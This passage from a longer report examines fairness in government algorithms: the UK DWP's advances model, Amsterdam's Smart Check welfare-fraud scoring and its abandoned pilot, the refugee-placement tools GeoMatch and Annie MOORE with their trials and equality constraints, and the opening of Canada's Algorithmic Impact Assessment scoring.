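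*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the department is also testing a model to help choose which existing claims to review, with staff making every decision. Claimants under review are asked to prove that their payments are right, and they can lose the benefit if they do not reply. A wrongful referral for review could do much more harm than a day's delay, so a ratio of 2.27 would be harder to excuse.

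### Can a formula settle it?

In their 2021 article "Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated", the law professor Sandra Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell studied how European courts decide discrimination cases and found no formula behind the decisions. A judge has to settle which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how bad the harm is, what statistics count as evidence, and whether the rule is justified. Judges have decided these points case by case, often by intuition. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call this contextual equality, and they argue that developers can't build it into software because the answers depend on facts and arguments that come up only in a dispute.

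A fixed range would have been little help in one British case. Employees used to need two years in a job before they could complain of unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio of the rates at which they failed the condition is 1.38, which does not. The European Court of Justice thought in 1999 that the gap did not look considerable. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords decided that it was large enough, partly because it had lasted for years. But the House of Lords also held that the government had justified the condition.

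Wachter and colleagues recommend that developers calculate a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of those who got the bad outcome with its share of those who got the good one, separately for people who are alike in some legitimate respect. For the advances model, the department might separate claimants with a previous benefit record from those without. Suppose the model refers 2 per cent of those with a record and 10 per cent of those without, whatever their nationality, and that 20 per cent of UK nationals and 80 per cent of non-UK nationals have no record. Then it refers 3.6 per cent of UK nationals and 8.4 per cent of non-UK nationals, a ratio of 2.33, but there is no gap within either category. Whether the overall gap is justified depends on whether having no record is a legitimate reason for suspicion or just a sign that someone arrived recently.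 The statistic can't be used to settle that, so Wachter and colleagues leave the verdict to people.

One objection is that a developer can't wait for a judge to rule, because somebody has to choose a threshold before the first claim arrives. A model that nobody adjusts for fairness still has a false positive rate for every group. If the developer doesn't pick a fairness measure, those rates depend on the training data and the drive for accuracy. Wachter and colleagues could accept most of this, since they offer a measure themselves and argue against treating a measure as the verdict.

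Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth raised a different problem in "Directly Discriminatory Algorithms", published in the *Modern Law Review*. They think lawyers have been too quick to assume that biased software is indirect discrimination, which can be lawful if justified. If an input is so closely tied to a protected characteristic that it amounts to the same thing, using it may be direct discrimination, which British law hardly ever allows anyone to justify, except in the case of age. On that view, the first step is to examine the inputs, but the department keeps the inputs to its advances model secret.

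The advances model also shows a weakness in relying on context. The department did more or less what a contextual approach requires. It calculated the ratios, weighed them against the savings, the safeguards and the short delay, and concluded that everything was reasonable, but it was judging its own model. A court would have made it respond to somebody who disagreed, explain the ratio of 2.27, correct its account of nationality and justify not using a milder model. Ines could bring such a case if she knew that the model had selected her, but the employee who checked her request can't tell her because the department withholds that information from employees to prevent bias.

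## Amsterdam's attempt to build an equal welfare score

Amsterdam's welfare office let outsiders test its model, whereas the Department for Work and Pensions judged its own and kept the inputs secret. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked the city for the code and documents behind Smart Check ("Slimme Check"), a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, and the city handed them over immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals, as described in Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Smart Check scored everyone who applied for welfare, Dutch or not. It probably has the fullest public record of any government attempt to design equality into a score.

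### What the city built

The city started designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke. Tax officials, helped by an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. In Amsterdam's own welfare system, a caseworker screened each application and could send it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy advisor, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*.

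The city wanted a model to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the stated purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

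Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the design of Smart Check. It was an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the score, and adds up the results. Selma, an invented applicant with Moroccan nationality, has had five addresses, which adds 0.5 to her total, while an earlier benefit claim subtracts 0.2. If the other inputs make no difference, a standard formula turns her total of 0.3 into a score of 0.57. The city's threshold was 0.56, so the model flags her. An official can see that her addresses were the reason, and that a total of 0.2 would have given her a score of 0.55, below the threshold.

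The model had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, but they knew the remaining inputs might still be proxies for them. For example, someone who arrived in Amsterdam recently and rents short-term will probably have had more addresses than someone who grew up there.

The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. Officials had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The shares differ because the people investigated had already looked suspicious, so the model learned little about ordinary applications. The city also admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

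### The first test

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

Lighthouse Reports published a fuller breakdown of the original model's results by Dutch nationality:

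| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures but better on the last. About four in ten flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with one in three on non-Dutch applicants. A city that looked only at this last measure would have concluded that the model was slightly too hard on Dutch applicants.

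The cause is the conflict in Chouldechova's formula. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the test merited investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. Both shares are far above 7 per cent, so the people tested resembled those in the old investigations more than they resembled ordinary applicants. The figures also imply that the model caught 59 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who merited investigation and 44 per cent of such Dutch applicants, so it was more likely to miss the Dutch ones.

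### Choosing what to equalise

The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because unjustified investigations harm people and it wanted any such harm to fall evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on how efficient the model's predictions were.

Amsterdam's data scientists had a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, which came from the University of Chicago and is reproduced in City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022). The user first decides whether to compare how many people a model selects or how many mistakes it makes. For mistakes, the user then considers whether the labels are trustworthy. If the labels are trustworthy, the user decides whether being selected helps or hurts people, and then whose risk of a mistake matters most. If selected people are investigated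 and the user counts everyone in the group, the tree leads to the measure Amsterdam chose. That measure is also practical because officials need to check only the people the model flags.

The question about labels deserved more attention. The city had admitted that its labels were partly subjective, and a user who doesn't trust the labels is supposed to turn to *counterfactual fairness*. This method tests whether the result would change if, for example, the person's nationality and everything that follows from it were different. But it requires agreement on what causes what, and the city notes in the handbook that people rarely agree on that.

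The chosen measure has another weakness because it divides by everyone in the group, including the people who did merit investigation. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the table to 13.70 per cent and nothing else had changed. Only about 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the test did not merit investigation, so the risk of a wrongful flag for those applicants would be 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. The model would pass the city's test even though an innocent non-Dutch applicant's risk was still about a third higher. This matters much less for ordinary applications. If 90 per cent of one group and 95 per cent of another are innocent, equal shares of wrongful flags leave innocent people in the first group with a risk only about 6 per cent higher.

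Even with guides like Amsterdam's, lawyers and data scientists often still don't know how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026).

### Reweighting the training data

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They used a method called *reweighting*, which leaves the old files and their labels unchanged but makes some files count more during training. The city's handbook lists a standard version by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders among its references. The example below applies that version to invented numbers for 1,000 past investigations. Of these, 400 were of people with a non-Western nationality and 600 of people with a Western one. Overall, 51 per cent of the files have the label "investigation worthy".

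| Group and label | Files | Files if nationality and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |
| Western, worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |

1. The developers count the files in each of the four categories. Here 60 per cent of the non-Western files are "worthy", and 45 per cent of the Western ones.
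2. They calculate how many files each category would contain if both groups had the overall share of 51 per cent.
3. They divide the second number by the first to get a weight.
4. They train the model again, and a mistake on a file with a weight of 1.23 now costs it 1.23 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary file.

With these weights, both groups count as "worthy" equally often in the training data, so raising the score for characteristics that non-Western applicants tend to share improves the model's fit less. The city's weights went in the same directions as these. One advantage over separate thresholds is that the developers need nationality only for training. The model doesn't use Selma's passport to score her, so an applicant with the same 15 inputs and a Dutch passport gets the same score.

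A drawback of the method is that it removes the link between nationality and the label whether caseworkers were prejudiced or one group really made more mistakes on the form.

Lighthouse Reports confirmed that the reweighted model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, so the reweighting worked by the city's own measure. In internal tests the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In the spring of 2023 the city entered Smart Check in the government's register of algorithms. The entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, includes the statement that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". The city last changed the entry in September 2025, and it now lists the model as out of use but still includes this statement.

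The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people. Men remained at a disadvantage because the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased the difference. Changing the weights changes the curves for all 15 inputs, so it can raise the scores of people unrelated to the original problem. The city had not noticed the disparity for parents because, as a spokesperson later explained, its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

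### The live pilot

In the pilot the model scored real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates this phase to June to August 2023, while the city counts the pilot from April. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes the safeguards. The city told applicants about the pilot on the form and let them opt out, though nobody did. An employee completed a six-question checklist before passing a flagged application to an investigator.

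The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It marked 408 of 1,582 applications (26 per cent) as worth investigating, while caseworkers used to flag about 7 per cent.

Accounts of how well the model worked conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. According to the city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city may have counted cases after the checklist had removed some of them, but its summary doesn't specify this. The accounts also disagree on whether caseworkers independently screened the same applications. If they did not, any comparison is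 with different applicants from an earlier period.

### Why the bias might have reversed

The threshold explains the number of flags better than it explains the reversal. The model learned from data in which about half the cases were "worthy", so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. If 7 per cent of applications deserve an investigation, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures assume that "worthy" files look the same in the training data as among ordinary applicants, and that the other files do too. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold. That would have meant fewer wrongful investigations, but the ratio between groups could still have improved or worsened. With the age estimates, a higher cut-off protected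 children overall but made the ratio worse.

Another possible explanation is that the applicants changed. The city had tested the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022, partly under pandemic restrictions, and ran the pilot in mid-2023. Reweighting corrects a gap of a particular size, so if the gap was smaller among the 2023 applicants, the same correction would go too far and put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. The published results fit this explanation but don't confirm it.

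Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose that 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women. A gap of 22 per cent would then mean that 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A model that treated men and women exactly alike would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Lighthouse Reports also compared people in eight ways, by gender, three age limits, two kinds of nationality, and full-time and part-time parenthood. With eight independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent standard, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one gap looks significant by accident. The pilot was therefore too small to show that the model was fair, and probably too small to show that it was unfair to women.

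The labels affect all these explanations because officials decided which flags were "wrong" in both the old investigations and the pilot. If they found fault with foreign applicants' papers more readily, Dutch applicants would only have seemed to be treated worse. In its account of the project, the city does not mention having a second official decide a sample of the files again.

Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that its audit relied on totals from tests the city ran, which could in principle have been wrong or even invented. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test files, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain, though the overall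 pattern stayed the same.

The eight comparisons also leave out combinations of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, raised this before the pilot. A model can flag migrants and women fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women. Checking for that takes much more data, because each combination contains fewer people.

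### The caseworkers' own bias

Before launch, the city tested its caseworkers in the same way as the model, which governments seldom do. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction to the original model, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

One mechanism could explain why a model trained on the office's own investigations had the reverse bias. Suppose caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds. More of those investigations would find nothing, so non-Dutch applicants would appear to be at fault more often in the old files. A model trained on these files would learn to associate fault with the characteristics that non-Dutch applicants share. The 60 and 47 per cent in the first test fit this account, but they would also fit if non-Dutch applicants really made more mistakes or if investigators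 judged them more harshly.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. De Zwart had recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and in April 2024 council members agreed with his decision. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

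The city's official reason for stopping the project was that it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of a city data protection commission that had approved the project, objects that nobody can do that. In her view, the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the harmful kinds. She is right that the standard was impossible, and the caseworkers would have failed it too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to a process the city had found biased. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' bias.

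The alderman still had a reasonable case for stopping. The city had set out to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more. Even on the city's more favourable account, nobody could show that the model treated people more equally than the caseworkers did, which was half the reason for building it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city had meant to test whether the model worked, not to continue whatever the result, and the city kept to that. Bodaar has since ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

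### The claimants' council

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and held two further meetings. In March 2022, before any of these results existed, the council wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

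It gave several reasons. It thought treating someone's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing every applicant's data was disproportionate, because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

The pilot figures lend some support to the last point. Three per cent of 1,582 applications is about 47. Even if the model had flagged all 47, at least 360 of the 408 people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could fairly reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which leave people in debt, but that makes it harder to explain why the next step was an investigation rather than a phone call.

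The city responded by removing age and other variables that might discriminate, and continued the project. On Openresearch.amsterdam, it says that participation played a crucial role in this. The council's advice improved the model, but the council had asked the city not to use a model at all, and the city treated its objections as design advice. Two months after the letter, when the council had already stopped taking part, the city published a handbook that recommends involving people affected by a model in choosing its definition of fairness.

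De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. That may be so. Governments often go ahead with policies that the people affected dislike, and a council of 15 can't veto an elected city government. But the city's elected councillors had no vote on the pilot either. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that officials informed them only in March 2023, after years of work.

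The council's position also seems common among claimants. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as its example, found that offering benefit recipients a right of appeal raised their trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. Officials can't answer this objection with a better fairness measure, because the claimants object to the scoring itself.

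Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was equally critical of the caseworkers and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the amount of paperwork claimants have to produce. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a tool would also make mistakes, and it might overlook migrants more often than others, but the people it selected would be offered money instead of a home visit.

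## Placing refugees by score, with equality as a constraint

De Zwart wanted software that finds people to help, and something similar already exists for refugees. After a country agrees to protect a refugee, officials often decide where she will live, and some now use software that recommends the place where she is most likely to find work.

Equality is easier to build into placement tools than into any of the scores described so far. A low score doesn't trigger an investigation. The tools learn from records of whether refugees found work, whereas a visa model may learn from officers' past refusals. And because several countries used to place refugees more or less at random, "no worse off than before" can be defined as having at least the chance of work a refugee would have had under random placement. But good places have limited room, so giving one family a slot may take it from another.

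### How the tools choose a place

GeoMatch comes from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. Annie MOORE, named after the first immigrant on record at Ellis Island, has advised the American resettlement agency HIAS since 2017. The two tools work in much the same way:

1. The software uses records of earlier refugees to estimate each new arrival's chance of finding work in each place. The Swiss version of GeoMatch uses gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language.
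2. It combines the estimates for the adults in a family, because officials place families together.
3. It searches for the assignment of families to places with the highest total, within each place's capacity.
4. An official accepts or changes the recommendation.

The third step is hard because officials must place families before they know who will arrive next. Annie MOORE at first treated each weekly batch separately, so a family in March could use up a slot that would have made far more difference to a family in June. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, changed the software to account for how useful a slot might be later in the year. In tests on HIAS data from 2014 to 2019, this version achieved over 98 per cent of the employment possible with perfect foresight, compared with under 90 per cent for approaches like the old one.

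### Estimates from past records

Kirk Bansak and colleagues published the first estimates for GeoMatch in *Science* in 2018. They trained the software on earlier arrivals and calculated where it would have sent later ones. Of the Swiss arrivals of 2013, 15 per cent had work in their third year, and the software predicted that 26 per cent would have had work under its placements. In the United States the figures were 34 and 47 per cent. In 2021 Ahani and another group of colleagues estimated from past records that Annie MOORE could raise early employment by 22 to 38 per cent.

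All these gains were predictions about placements that never happened. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain how such predictions can mislead. If a refugee's true chance of work is 30 per cent in each of ten towns, the software's estimates will scatter around 30, and the highest might be 40. The software picks that town, and researchers who use the same estimate to evaluate the choice will report a gain of 10 points that doesn't exist. In a simulation where placement had no effect on anyone's chances, the method behind the early results for both tools still produced gains.

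GeoMatch's developers replied in Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The American agency had placed people almost at random, so some refugees had by chance gone to the town the software would have chosen. The developers used these refugees' actual jobs to correct or replace the predictions. On the original data, the corrected gain was between 10 and 21 percentage points, depending on the method, against an original estimate of 13. This is decent evidence that the winner's curse did not produce the first result. But few refugees had gone to the chosen town, so the margins of error are wide. On a newer dataset, the method that relies only on recorded jobs gave a gain of 4 points, with a range from minus 7 to plus 16.

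### What happened in the field

A randomised trial in Switzerland gives better evidence. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss migration authority randomly divided about 2,000 cases (families or single people) between January 2020 and June 2023. Half got GeoMatch's recommendation for one of the 26 cantons. The other half got a recommendation that the computer drew at random under identical quotas, which is close to the normal procedure. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew whether a recommendation came from GeoMatch or the random draw.

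Adults in the second group worked in 22.3 per cent of their first 36 months. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, a little over three weeks of extra work in three years, though the confidence interval only just excluded zero. The gain grew with time. In the 36th month, someone had a job in 47.7 per cent of cases without GeoMatch, and GeoMatch raised this by 5.2 points, so roughly one more case in every 19 had someone in work.

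The developers ran this trial themselves, but they could hardly have influenced the result, because they registered their plan before they received the employment data, which came from employers' reports. Among individual adults, the gain in the 36th month was 4.6 points, less than half of the 11 predicted in 2018. The trial was a harder test, since the software had no information on education or work history and could use only half of the available slots.

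GeoMatch had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain in months worked was 3.9 points. The developers blame the pandemic for the earlier result, because the software was trained on data from before lockdowns disrupted the labour market. This is plausible, and they had warned of the problem in their plan, but they had not planned to compare the years.

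The developers estimate that the tool would bring the state a net gain of about 1,300 Swiss francs per adult over three years. This estimate assumes a running cost of 50 francs per adult and leaves out the cost of building the software.

The trial included a kind of equality constraint. Switzerland spreads the larger nationality groups across the cantons in fixed proportions, so GeoMatch could not send Afghans as a group to cantons with few jobs. The rule exists to share refugees among the cantons, but it can work against the refugees, for example by sending most members of a French-speaking group to German-speaking cantons. Earlier research found that living on the side of the French–German language border where their language was spoken more than doubled refugees' employment over five years.

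The quota also protects only nationalities. Women made up 16 per cent of the adults, or about 345 people, so even a 5-point gain or loss for them could easily have gone unnoticed.

There is less evidence from the Netherlands. The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) started a GeoMatch project in 2021, aiming to raise first-year employment by four percentage points. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes plans for a randomised trial there, but no results have appeared. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* reports that COA intended to expand the tool to thousands of people a year, but Welfens and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the project had stopped during the pilot phase.

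### Two families and two places

Even the Swiss trial can't show which refugees would have done better without GeoMatch. An invented example illustrates why some might have. Two families, the Hailes from Eritrea and the Nooris from Afghanistan, arrive together, and towns X and Y can each take one family. The Hailes have a 60 per cent chance of work in X and 30 per cent in Y. The Nooris have a 50 per cent chance in X and 10 per cent in Y.

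| Assignment | Hailes' chance | Nooris' chance | Expected number of families in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailes to Y, Nooris to X | 30% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Hailes to X, Nooris to Y | 60% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Lottery | 45% | 30% | 0.75 |

Software that maximises the total sends the Hailes to Y, which leaves them 15 points below their average chance in an even lottery. The other assignment leaves the Nooris 20 points below theirs. Weighting the lottery also pushes one family below its average, so guaranteeing that no family does worse than in an even lottery gives up the whole gain from maximising the total. The lottery still sends one family to Y, though both have an equal chance of avoiding it.

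This conflict arises because both families do better in X. If the Nooris' figures were reversed, with 10 per cent in X and 50 per cent in Y, each family could go to its better town, the total would be 1.10 and nobody would lose. The gains from matching are most harmless when they come from differences like these.

The example also bears on a criticism of the Dutch tool. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) studied 35 documents that they and the newsroom Follow the Money obtained under freedom of information law. Charts in the developers' technical documentation rank the inputs by their influence on the predictions in each region. Age, sex, marital status, country of origin and language rank high, and work experience ranks low. Alajak and colleagues conclude that the tool doesn't really match skills to regions and risks discriminating. They also think it steers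 people with weak prospects to weak regions.

The charts don't quite establish this. If being male added 20 points to a person's chances in every region, sex would rank high in every chart but wouldn't affect where anyone went. Adding 20 points to the Hailes' chances in both places raises both totals by 0.20, and the Nooris still go to X. Placement depends on how much more a family gains than its competitors from being in the better place. In the example, the family with the better chances everywhere doesn't get the better place.

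More worryingly, maximising total employment can hurt the group with the worst prospects. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups of 50 people and two places with 50 slots each. Members of group A have a 90 per cent chance of work in the first place and 70 per cent in the second, while members of group B have 20 and 10 per cent. Total employment is highest when all of A goes to the first place and all of B to the second, but group B then has half the chance of work it would have in the other place.

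### A guarantee for groups

Freund and colleagues turn "no worse than a lottery" into a rule that the software must obey, but apply it to groups instead of families. For a group with N members, let w(t, j) be member t's predicted chance of work in place j, let a(t) be the place the software picks for t, and let c(j) be place j's share of all the slots. The rule is

(1/N) Σₜ w(t, a(t)) ≥ (1/N) Σₜ Σⱼ c(j) w(t, j)

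The left side is the group's average chance under the software's assignment, and the right side is its average chance in a lottery. The software still maximises total employment, but only among assignments that satisfy this condition for every group.

Defining groups more broadly leaves more room for gains but protects each family less. If the Hailes and the Nooris belong to the same group, sending the Hailes to Y satisfies the rule, because the group's average is 40 per cent, compared with 37.5 under the lottery. The Hailes are still 15 points worse off. If Eritreans and Afghans are separate groups and no one else has arrived, the same assignment breaks the rule, and only the lottery is left.

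Families arrive one at a time, so the software has to apply the rule without knowing the final averages. For each place, it deducts from a refugee's score an amount that reflects how much later arrivals may need the slots there. It also multiplies the scores of groups that are likely to fall short. Suppose a refugee has a 20 per cent chance in X and 10 per cent in Y, and the deduction is 0.15 for X and zero for Y. Her score is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 for X and 0.10 for Y, so she goes to Y. If her group's scores count double, she gets 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 for X and 0.20 for Y, so she goes to X. A second version also keeps some slots in reserve, because deductions and multipliers alone don't reliably protect very small groups.

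Freund and colleagues tested this on 1,175 refugees in the United States, grouped by country of origin, and 1,543 in the Netherlands, grouped by age or by education. With or without the lottery guarantee, the software reached about 99 per cent of the best possible employment in the American data and 98 per cent in the Dutch, whereas random placement reached 67 and 46 per cent. A stricter rule, which raises the worst-off group's average as far as possible, reduced total employment by up to 2 per cent, and protecting small groups as well reduced it by up to 1 per cent more.

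The lottery guarantee reduces total expected employment only slightly, for two reasons. First, maximising employment without the guarantee already satisfied it for most groups, except some small nationalities. Second, swapping two similar people can matter greatly to them but barely change the total. Suppose one person has a 70 per cent chance of a job in X and 40 per cent in Y, and another has 68 and 39. Moving the first from X to Y and the second from Y to X lowers the expected number of jobs by only 0.01.

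The guarantee is approximate. In the American tests, the version with reserved slots brought the worst-treated country group to at least 92 per cent of its promised level on average. The guarantee also covers predicted chances, which Freund and colleagues assumed were right. During the pandemic, the Swiss software's predictions barely distinguished better from worse cantons among those it ranked near the top. A group might have met its guaranteed level in those predictions but done worse in practice. The Swiss trial didn't test the guarantee, because it kept the tool's method fixed from 2020.

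A government still has to choose the groups and the rule. The method puts each person in one group, so a 58-year-old Eritrean woman can count as Eritrean, as older or as a woman, but not as all three. The lottery standard also leaves in place whatever inequality the lottery produced. It guarantees an older refugee with poor chances everywhere that those chances will not get worse, whereas the stricter rule is meant to improve them.

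### What a job leaves out

The guarantee concerns work, which can be measured in different ways. The Dutch tool counted a family as a success if at least one member had any job in the first year, so a single day's work was enough. Switzerland used each adult's share of months worked over three years, averaged within the family.

The choice of definition can decide where a family goes. Suppose a husband has a 70 per cent chance of finding work in X and 50 per cent in Y, while his wife has 10 per cent in X and 40 per cent in Y. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds work is 73 per cent in X and 70 per cent in Y, so the Dutch definition favours X. Their average chance is 40 per cent in X and 45 per cent in Y, so the Swiss definition favours Y. The wife's career counts for less under the Dutch definition, although neither formula includes sex.

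GeoMatch's developers also estimated that leaving out sensitive inputs such as religion and ethnicity would reduce the projected saving to the Dutch state from €5.3 million a year to €4.5 million. Alajak and colleagues call the difference monetised ethnic profiling. It can also be read as an argument for leaving those inputs out, because the government could have kept about 85 per cent of the saving.

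Some needs are considered before scores are calculated. American agencies place refugees near any relatives they have in the country, and Switzerland makes exceptions for close family and health. An aunt or an old friend usually counts for less. Safety is harder to score. Living near compatriots improves refugees' job prospects in Switzerland, but some refugees fled from their compatriots, and a model that predicts only employment will still recommend placing them near compatriots, without warning.

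Refugees know much of this about themselves, so the obvious remedy is to ask them. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose that the government set a minimum for average predicted employment and then let families choose in turn, as long as the minimum can still be met. Suppose the Nooris choose first and want to live in Y, where an aunt lives. If the minimum is 35 per cent, they can go there, because the two families' predicted employment would total 0.70, an average of exactly 35 per cent. If the minimum is 38 per cent, they must go to X. The rule makes explicit how much predicted employment would be lost by granting their wish, and a family gains nothing by misreporting its preferences.

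Re:Match, a small project that involved the refugees in matching, moved 78 Ukrainians from Poland to six German municipalities in 2023, as Smith, Celeste and colleagues (2024) describe in *Re:Match*. Berlin Governance Platform's *Transition to Stability* reports that 63 per cent of participants agreed after a year that their municipality was still a good fit, up from 58 per cent at six months. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an organisation that helped run the project also evaluated it, and the figures have no comparison group.

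In most cases, refugees can refuse a placement only by giving something up. In the Netherlands, someone who turns down suitable housing can lose their place in the reception centre. Refugees in the United States can move, but may lose their reception benefits if they leave the area in the first 90 days. Swiss law restricts moves between cantons, and in the trial's control group only 5.4 per cent of cases had a member living outside the first canton within three years. Because moves are restricted, this low figure doesn't show whether people were content with their canton.

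In the Netherlands, about a fifth of refugees move to another region. The developers excluded them from the training data because they could not tell which region to credit for a later job. That is a sensible technical reason, but the exclusion removes the people most likely to have had a bad match.

In COA's procedure, GeoMatch suggested three regions after an interview, staff could add up to three more, and a separate official chose one. COA could easily have given refugees a say by letting each family rank the listed regions before the official decided. Popular regions would have filled up and some families would have missed their first choice, but COA would have learned how often families preferred the region with the best job prospects.

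## Putting a number on rights in impact assessments

The scores described so far grade people, but Canada's government also grades the software. Since April 2020, federal departments have had to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a new system that makes or supports decisions about people. This questionnaire converts officials' answers into points, and the points into one of four impact levels, with more duties at higher levels. The German bill has no such formula and leaves officials to decide how much checking is enough.

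### From answers to a level

The current formula appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide from the office that sets rules for federal departments. It has four steps:

1. Officials answer 65 questions about risk. The points add up to the *raw impact score*, which can reach 169.
2. They answer 41 questions about safeguards, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy. These produce the *mitigation score*, which can reach 77.
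3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, which takes 62 points, they deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise they deduct nothing.
4. They divide the result by 169, and the percentage gives the level.

The risk questions fall into six areas of unequal weight:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
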